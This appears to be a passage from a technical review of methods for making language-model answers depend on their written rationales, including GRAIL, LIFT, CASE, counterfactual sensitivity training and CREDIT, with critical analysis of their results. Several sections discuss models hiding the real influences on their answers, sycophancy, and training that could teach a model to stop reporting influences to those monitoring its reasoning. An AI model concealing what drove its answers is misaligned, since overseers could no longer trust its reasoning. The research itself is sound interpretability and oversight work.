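GRAIL, a method by Pala and colleagues, addresses a weakness of GRPO without using human rationales. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so in a long, correct solution to a mathematics problem, a filler word gets as much credit as the decisive step.

The method first computes the loss on the final answer tokens, given everything before them:

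*L*ₐₙₛ = −Σ log *P*(answer token | preceding text)

One backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the embedding **e**ₜ of every reasoning token. The saliency of token *t* is

*s*ₜ = ‖ ∂*L*ₐₙₛ/∂**e**ₜ ⊙ **e**ₜ ‖

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and ‖ ‖ is the length of the result. A few tokens have scores thousands of times higher than the rest, so the program takes logarithms and standardises them within the response:

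*w*ₜ = 1 + 0.5 × (log *s*ₜ − mean) / (standard deviation)

It then limits the weights to between 0.5 and 5 and multiplies the response's advantage by them. Pala and colleagues compute the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If three of eight responses are correct, a wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 3/8 = −0.375. A token whose log saliency is two standard deviations above the mean gets a weight of 2 and a credit of −0.75, while a token with the minimum weight gets a credit of −0.19. Training treats the weights as constants, so it never differentiates the saliency.

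Some weights are fixed by hand. The answer tokens always get a weight of 5, because their saliency tends to be low, and the markers around the answer get 1. Tokens after the answer cannot affect it, so they also get 1, which lets the model keep learning when to stop.

Across five models and six mathematics benchmarks, GRAIL raised average accuracy over GRPO by about 3.6 points. For Qwen3-8B the average rose from 57.7% to 62.0%. Almost half of that gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.8%. With three attempts per problem, that is 43 correct attempts instead of 33.

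The headline results for the two Qwen3 models also come from a variant that applies the weights only to wrong responses:

| Responses that GRAIL reweights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Correct only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Wrong only | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| All | 58.2 | 58.8 |

The version described in the method's derivation, which reweights every response, gained 3.0 points on the smaller model and 1.1 on the larger. If the researchers chose the best variant by its benchmark scores, those scores somewhat overstate the gain. A significance test over all pairs of model and benchmark gave *p* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, but it measures consistency across benchmarks. The variation between training runs is unknown because the settings list a single random seed.

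The gradient seems to matter. When Pala and colleagues computed it at deeper layers instead of at the embeddings, the average for Qwen3-4B fell steadily, from 58.2% to 53.4% at the second-to-last layer. That is below the GRPO average, even though the answer tokens presumably kept their weight of 5, so emphasising the answer is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

It is less clear that the weights reflect which steps are important. They are highest in the first and last tenth of the reasoning, whatever those parts contain. Every later token can attend to the opening tokens, and the closing tokens are next to the answer, so both tend to have large gradients. In between, the average weight is about 1 for correct responses and higher for wrong ones. Pala and colleagues suggest that the higher weights mark the places where the reasoning went wrong, but they did not compare the weights with known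 errors.

The length of a vector is never negative, so a step that argues against the final answer can get the same weight as one that argues for it. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) keeps the sign. It uses a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and estimates how the score *R* would change if a neutral token replaced token *t*:

influence = (**e**ₜ − **e**ₙₑᵤₜᵣₐₗ) · ∂*R*/∂**e**ₜ

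*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to a token when GRPO's update at that position points in the direction that raises the reward. The gradients come from a frozen reward model, so the model being trained can change them only by changing its text. GRAIL instead takes its gradients from the model being trained.

GRAIL does not require people to annotate the rationale, which does not exist until the model writes it. However, it does not establish whether the answer should depend on the tokens it emphasises. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours option B, chooses B for that reason and happens to be right. The gradient on that sentence is large, so reweighting correct responses would reinforce the bad reason more strongly than plain GRPO does. Pala and colleagues also did not test whether training made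 answers depend more on the written steps.

### Gradients that concern parameters instead

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses spurious features with a method called SART, which uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters. These gradients can show that a training example pulls the model in an unhelpful direction, but not which words in the example are responsible, so they are not attributions.

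SART compares the gradient **g** of each training example with the gradient **g**ᵥ of a validation set. An example looks suspicious if the cosine *C* between the two is low, or if a large share *Q* of its gradient comes from the answer tokens and little from the reasoning. With the published settings, its score and weight in training are

*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *C*) + max(0, *Q* − 0.5)

weight = exp(−3*S*)

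For *C* = −0.1 and *Q* = 0.8, the score is 0.7 and the weight is 0.12. When *C* is below 0.3, the method also changes the gradient's direction by removing the part of **g** that lies along **g**ᵥ. This helps if *C* is negative, because that part would increase the validation loss, but if *C* is between 0 and 0.3, the method removes the part that would have reduced the loss.

Average accuracy reportedly rose from 68.8% to 92.5%, and accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 19.4% to 87.9%. But the model had only 3.2 million parameters, and the three tasks were artificial yes/no problems. In one, the model decides whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. The shortcut determined the labels of 70% of the training examples but none of the 500 validation examples.

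The method therefore depends on clean data, which developers often lack. None of the 11 methods in the comparison simply adds those 500 examples to its training data. The search over settings also lists 87.6% and 74.2% for the same settings that reportedly gave 92.5% and 87.9%, so the figures are inconsistent unless the two tables cover different tasks or runs. On the addition task, the "reasoning consistency" score equals accuracy for every method listed, so it adds no evidence about reasoning. At most, the paper shows that the idea can work on a small constructed problem, and its method does not check what a generated rationale contributes to an answer.

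### Checking the scores by deletion

Researchers could check this kind of training without gradients by using AttriCoT, the sentence-deletion method of Wei and colleagues described earlier. For GRAIL, they could average its weights over each sentence and compare each average with how much removing that sentence affects the answer.

Suppose GRAIL gives an average weight of 1.6 to an opening sentence that restates the question, and 0.9 to the key calculation. If removing the opening sentence lowers the answer's log probability by 0.1 and removing the calculation lowers it by 1.4, the opening sentence's weight probably reflects its position. Running the same comparison before and after training would show whether the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. The coefficients for the prompt would show whether the answers had come to depend less on the question directly.

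Wei and colleagues' own measurements give some reason to run this check. In four reasoning models, the average influence of a sentence on later ones was roughly flat through the middle of the reasoning but varied at the beginning and end. In two of the models, influence fell towards the end on school mathematics problems and rose on logic puzzles. In a third, it fell at the beginning and again at the end. High influence at both ends is evidently not a general rule, though these results don't contradict the pattern in GRAIL's weights, because they cover influence on all later sentences and not just the answer.

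AttriCoT was evaluated by removing the sentences it ranked highest, up to 20% of the preceding text, and measuring the fall in log probability. On the school mathematics problems, the area under the resulting curve was 3% to 19% larger than for the better version of Thought Anchors, its closest competitor. Asking language models to rank the sentences did much worse, reaching only 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's area even with the best prompt. The test favours AttriCoT because it computes its scores by the same kind of deletion.

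A variant that needs less computation set the attention to a sentence to zero in one layer and estimated the effect from there, but it reached only about a third to a half of AttriCoT's area. Saliency-R1 adds up contributions from all layers, so this result does not apply to it directly, but it is another reason to test attention-based scores by changing the input.

Deletion can also miss sentences that matter. If two sentences state the same result, removing either one may change nothing, and both then get a score near zero. Wei and colleagues also tried removing pairs of sentences, which improved the area by less than 1% on the school problems, but their linear model cannot represent two sentences that substitute for each other. AttriCoT is also too slow to replace GRAIL's gradient at every training step. A prompt and response with 50 sentences needs about 50 forward passes, or 400 for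 a group of eight responses, whereas GRAIL needs one forward and one backward pass per response. Using AttriCoT to check a few hundred responses at intervals during training would take much less compute.

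## Training the answer to depend on the written rationale

One direct test of whether an answer depends on a sentence in the rationale is to delete the sentence and measure how the answer changes. Several research groups have turned such tests into training methods. A program edits the rationale or the prompt, reruns the model, and trains on the result. Training needs only first derivatives because the program changes the text itself instead of measuring a local derivative.

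Perturbation training for classifiers also edits the input but requires the output to stay the same, whereas most of the methods here train the answer to change when the rationale does. Fine-tuning on human explanations does not teach this dependence, because annotators explain only the correct label. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers may even weaken it. Basu and Chakraborty cite a result by Han and colleagues (2026) in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. This result is hard to reconcile with Basu and Chakraborty's own conclusion that reinforcement learning makes reasoning steps matter.

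FRODO, an early example introduced by Paul and colleagues in 2024, uses one model to write the rationale and a second to read it and answer. The first learns by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The second learns from an objective that favours answers that follow from the supplied rationale, even a counterfactual one written by a language model. But the second model also receives the question, so it can still answer without using the rationale.

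### Penalising an unchanged answer

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, work with a single model. It writes a rationale *r* for a prompt *x*, and a small editing network corrupts the rationale, for example by swapping a minus sign for a plus sign. If a checking program finds that the original reasoning was valid and the edited version *r*′ is not, training minimises

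*L* = −log *p*(*a*\* | *x*, *r*) − *λ* KL( *p*(· | *x*, *r*) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *r*′) )

where *a*\* is the correct answer. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second subtracts the KL divergence between the answer probabilities before and after the edit, so the loss is higher when the answer stays the same. The method is called counterfactual sensitivity regularisation.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. If the probability is still 0.9 after the edit, the divergence is 0 and the loss is 0.11. If it drops to 0.1, the divergence is 1.76, and with *λ* = 0.5 the loss is −0.77. If it drops to 0.001, the loss is −2.84. The divergence has no upper limit, so training can always lower the loss by making the drop more extreme. The loss also does not specify which answer should replace the original one.

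The researchers measure success by the percentage of correctly answered questions on which a logical edit changes the answer. The table shows this percentage and the accuracy for Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model. The process reward model is a comparison method that trains with a score for each reasoning step.

| Task | Answer changes, ordinary fine-tuning | Answer changes, process reward model | Answer changes, new method | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, new method |
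|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 22.4 | 52.3 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| Multi-document questions | 25.1 | 49.8 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| Formal logic | 19.8 | 47.9 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Biomedical questions | 28.7 | 41.4 | 67.3 | 70.8 | 70.1 |

This measure is close to what the loss rewards, so a large gain is unsurprising. Two other results are more informative. A model trained only on edits to arithmetic operators changed its answer after 71.4% of edits to comparison signs, compared with 12.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the multi-document questions, its answers also stayed the same after paraphrasing more often (94.3%, compared with 78.2%), so it had not become sensitive to every change in wording.

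Akter and colleagues claim gains of up to 70 percentage points in their abstract, but the largest gain in their main comparison is 62.7. The claimed 8.7% training overhead is for an optimised version that starts from an already trained model and applies the extra term to only some of the tokens. The unoptimised version has a 92.5% overhead and scores only slightly higher, at 86.2% on school mathematics.

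The work has also changed over time. Basu and Chakraborty cite it under another name, causal consistency regularisation. The appendix describes a set of block-stacking problems that is missing from the main results. It also contains two breakdowns of the method's failures, one based on 600 cases and the other on 2,847. These inconsistencies look like remnants of different drafts, and they make it harder to tell which experiment produced which figure.

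### Scoring a step by replacing it

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use edits to select and weight training examples. Their program replaces step *i* of a rationale with an irrelevant statement, taken from a collection of about 350,000 facts and equations and rewritten in the style of the original step. The model then writes the rest of the rationale again, which gives an altered rationale *r*⁽ⁱ⁾. The step's score is the drop in the log probability of the original answer:

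*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) − log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*⁽ⁱ⁾)

In one example, the prompt explains that happy hardcore is a kind of dance music and that funerals are sombre and usually involve no dancing, then asks whether playing happy hardcore at a funeral would be unusual. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered correctly after four steps, each with a score of 0.000. After training, it answered correctly after three steps, each with a score of about 3. The first step scored 2.976, so replacing it made the correct answer about 20 times less likely (*e*²·⁹⁷⁶ ≈ 19.6), equivalent to a fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.05.

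The trained model clearly depends more on its written steps. But the prompt already contains every fact needed for the answer, so a model that ignored the irrelevant sentence and returned to the prompt would still answer correctly. In this example, greater dependence also means that one bad sentence is enough to make the model answer incorrectly.

The model trains on the altered rationales that score between 0.5 and 8. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the model usually ignores the replacement or corrects itself at scores below 0.5, and usually writes incoherent text at scores above 8. The loss covers only the text after the replaced step, so the model does not learn to write irrelevant facts. Higher-scoring examples get more weight, and the program adds the correct answer to those above a threshold.

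Adding the correct answer works against the method's purpose. The reasoning before it has gone off course, so these tokens teach the model to answer correctly despite its rationale. The results for Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems fit this explanation:

| Training | Average step score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.58 | 90 |
| LIFT, no weight on correct answers | 3.14 | 39 |
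| LIFT, half weight | 1.81 | 82 |
| LIFT, full weight | 1.33 | 87 |

Without the correct answers, the model depended most on its rationales but gave the right answer less than half as often as the baseline.

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy at full weight. However, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same problems fell from 50% to 41%, more than the two error margins combined. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 77% to 84%. Dependence on the rationale also increased on a test that the method does not train for, in which a step and everything after it are removed. On this test, the average drop in log probability for Qwen3-8B on mathematics rose from 3.47 to 4.66, so the model had not just learned to react to irrelevant facts.

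### Blocking the path from prompt to answer

CASE, the method by Wang and colleagues, combines training with a change to how the model runs. The goal is for the prompt to affect the answer only through the rationale. The method uses four training sets, illustrated here with the earlier pair of sentences about a dog that swims and a dog asleep in his bed. (Wang and colleagues used other datasets.)

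| Training set | Prompt | Rationale | Answer | Text in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sentence pair | A dog cannot sleep while he swims | Contradiction | Rationale and answer |
| Counterfactual rationale | Sentence pair | The dog may go to bed after his swim | Neither | Answer |
| Biased prompt | Sentence pair and a hint that favours "neither" | A dog cannot sleep while he swims | Contradiction | Answer |
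| Empty prompt | None | A dog cannot sleep while he swims | Contradiction | Answer |

For one example from each set, the loss is

*L* = −log *p*(*r*, *a* | *x*) − log *p*(*a*′ | *x*, *r*′) − log *p*(*a* | *x*′, *r*) − log *p*(*a* | *r*)

where *r*′ and *a*′ are the counterfactual rationale and its answer, and *x*′ is the biased prompt. The standard and counterfactual examples have the same prompt but different answers, so a model that ignores the rationale cannot fit both. Leaving the counterfactual rationale out of the loss keeps the model from learning to write bad arguments.

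When the trained model answers a new question, the program sets the attention from the answer's tokens to the question's tokens to zero in every layer. The answer's tokens can still attend to the rationale, which the model has written in the normal way, and to the options in multiple-choice questions.

Wang and colleagues combine four measures in a geometric mean. The first is the share of answers that change when dots replace the rationale, and the second is a score for how late in the rationale the model settles on its answer. The third is the share of answers that change with a counterfactual rationale, and the fourth is the share that change with a counterfactual question while the rationale stays the same. Only the fourth should be low, so they subtract it from 1 before taking the mean. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions.

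| Version | Dots replace rationale | Late decision | Different rationale | Different question | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Attention block only | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

Across three models and four datasets, the combined score was on average 37% higher than the strongest competing method's in each case, with similar average accuracy. But on these science questions, the attention block alone achieves 96% of the gain over the original model, so the result provides little evidence about the training's effect.

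The block also makes some of the tests easy to pass. When dots replace the rationale, the answer's tokens can attend to neither the question nor any reasoning. Guessing at random among four options would change the answer 75% of the time, fairly close to the measured 64%. Changing the question has almost no effect because the answer's tokens cannot attend to it. But on yes/no questions, where the statement to judge has to stay visible, changing the question altered 48% of Llama's answers with CASE and 38% without it.

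Even when attention to the question is blocked, the answer can still use information about the question carried in the internal states at the rationale's positions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count that information as part of the path through the rationale, although a person reading the rationale could not see it.

They also tested FRODO, which raised Llama's combined score on harder science questions from 0.297 to 0.565 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.332 to 0.188. When the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions, FRODO averaged 0.365, compared with 0.366 for the original models and 0.650 for CASE. The attention block works the same way on any dataset, which probably accounts for much of CASE's advantage.

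### Dependence and correctness

These methods assume that an answer which depends more on its rationale is more faithful. An example from Akter and colleagues shows a problem with measuring this. Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The rationale ends with "20 - 8 = 12", and the researchers change this to "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answers 12, and the model trained with their method answers 28. They take this as evidence that only the trained model uses its reasoning, but an answer of 12 could arise in three ways:

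| How the model gets its answer | Answer | Uses the rationale | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem from the question alone | 12 | No | No |
| Copies the result written in the last step | 12 | Yes | No |
| Notices the wrong sign and corrects it | 12 | Yes | No |
| Recalculates the edited sum | 28 | Yes | Yes |

The test therefore counts a model as unfaithful if it corrects a planted error, and the loss penalises the correction. This is partly justified because the model has to answer straight after the edited text. It cannot write down its correction, so the rationale the reader sees does not explain the answer.

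LIFT lets the model continue writing after the replacement. If the model writes that the last sentence was irrelevant and then answers correctly, the complete rationale explains the answer. If it continues without comment and gives the same answer, the replaced step probably did not matter. Both cases can score below 0.5, and LIFT leaves both out of the training data. A program that looked for an explicit correction could keep the first.

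An answer can also depend completely on a bad rationale. A model that writes "the professor favours B, so the answer is B" would pass a dependence test if editing the sentence to say C changed its answer to C. A hint that acts only through the rationale, as in the earlier example, is harder to detect. CASE's attention block would not reduce the hint's effect. CASE's biased-prompt examples would not directly reduce it either, because they supply a good rationale and train only the answer.

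Basu and Chakraborty found that models whose individual reasoning steps mattered more were also more prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken view. They therefore multiply their score for how much the steps matter by 1 minus the rate of sycophancy. Across 11 models, the combined score correlated at 0.66 with how well the models detected errors. Eleven models are too few to show how general this is, but the result is a reason to measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning separately from how good the reasoning is.

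### Training models to report what influenced them

Another approach trains the model to describe accurately what its answer depends on, whether or not that dependence is desirable. Hase and Potts (2026) apply this to the rationale in Counterfactual Simulation Training. According to Basu and Chakraborty, the method rewards a rationale that helps a simulator predict how the model would respond to a different input.

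Suppose a model chooses B because a professor favours B. The simulator reads the rationale and predicts the model's answer for a version of the prompt in which the professor favours C. If the rationale mentions the professor's influence, the simulator can correctly predict C. If it gives only scientific reasons for B, the simulator will probably predict B and be wrong. The reward therefore favours disclosing a bad reason over hiding it. This method can detect only influences that the altered inputs test, and a simulator with good knowledge of the subject may predict some answers without the rationale.

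Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, train the statement that accompanies a model's final answer. The model sees a question together with outside information, such as a user's suggestion or a search result, and ends its response with a line naming what it relied on. To test whether the model relied on a suggestion, they remove it and sample four new answers. If the original answer matched the suggestion and at most one of the new answers does, the suggestion counts as influential. If at least three match, it does not. They discard cases with two matches.

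Four samples give a noisy label. If the model would give the suggested answer 30% of the time without the suggestion, the program labels the suggestion influential in 65% of cases and not influential in 8%, and discards the rest.

The method, CREDIT, then corrects the last line of the response and leaves the reasoning and answer unchanged. If a suggestion influenced the answer, CREDIT names it in the new line and adds, "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, it writes that the answer relied on nothing. Fine-tuning on these responses teaches the model when to give credit.

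The researchers measure balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model credits a suggestion that influenced it and how often it withholds credit from one that did not. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others, so it scored (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66, the best result among 11 leading models without the training. A model that always or never gives credit scores 0.50.

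CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Training with the same statements assigned to random examples left accuracy at chance, so CREDIT had taught the model more than a format. The overall figure is less impressive given that a simple rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, scores between 0.76 and 0.89. But this rule does not distinguish answers that the suggestion changed from answers the model would have given anyway, while CREDIT did so better than chance for every model and question set.

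Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which would help someone who monitors the reasoning but not a user who sees only the answer. Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at acknowledging other sources of information, while training on four kinds of information transferred partly to new kinds.

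CREDIT measures which parts of the input the answer depends on, not whether the answer depends on the rationale. A model could correctly report a suggestion's influence on its answer and still write reasoning that had no effect on that answer.

### Where human rationales would enter

Most of these methods use no human rationales. Their labels come from the model's own behaviour, which makes them easy to collect, but that behaviour cannot show what the model should have relied on.

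In FRODO, people filter the rationales that a language model generates. Akter and colleagues' method lets people list words that should change the answer when altered, such as "prevents" or "treatment" in biomedical reasoning. This list is a task-level rationale, like Liu and Avci's list of identity terms. With 47 predefined terms, edits changed 67.3% of answers to biomedical questions, compared with 58.9% when a program found the terms. For LIFT, an annotator could mark which steps deserve a high score and which corrections the training data should keep.

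CASE could use human explanations in place of the rationales that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for it. The explanations collected by Camburu and colleagues would suit the standard, biased-prompt and empty-prompt sets, but someone would still have to write the convincing arguments for wrong labels that the counterfactual set needs. People could also write the rationales that LIFT and the method of Akter and colleagues edit, but Macar and colleagues found that models often respond weakly to reasoning they did not generate.

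The biased-prompt set comes closest to an annotation mask. A person could mark the words in a prompt that should not matter, and a program could change those words while keeping the correct answer. To cover the effect on the rationale as well, training would have to add the term

−log *p*(*r* | *x*′)

which rewards the model for writing the same good rationale despite the change. Wang and colleagues leave this term out. Adding it would address hints that act through the rationale, but like the prompt-to-rationale penalty, it could also discourage the model from mentioning a hint to reject it.

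A human rationale would be the wrong target for Counterfactual Simulation Training and CREDIT, because a person's reason for a label is not evidence of what influenced the model. People could instead judge the influences the model reports. For a factual question, relying on a search result may be acceptable, but relying on the user's guess is not. Training could then discourage unacceptable influences, but if it penalised the reports and not the influences themselves, the model could learn to stop reporting them.
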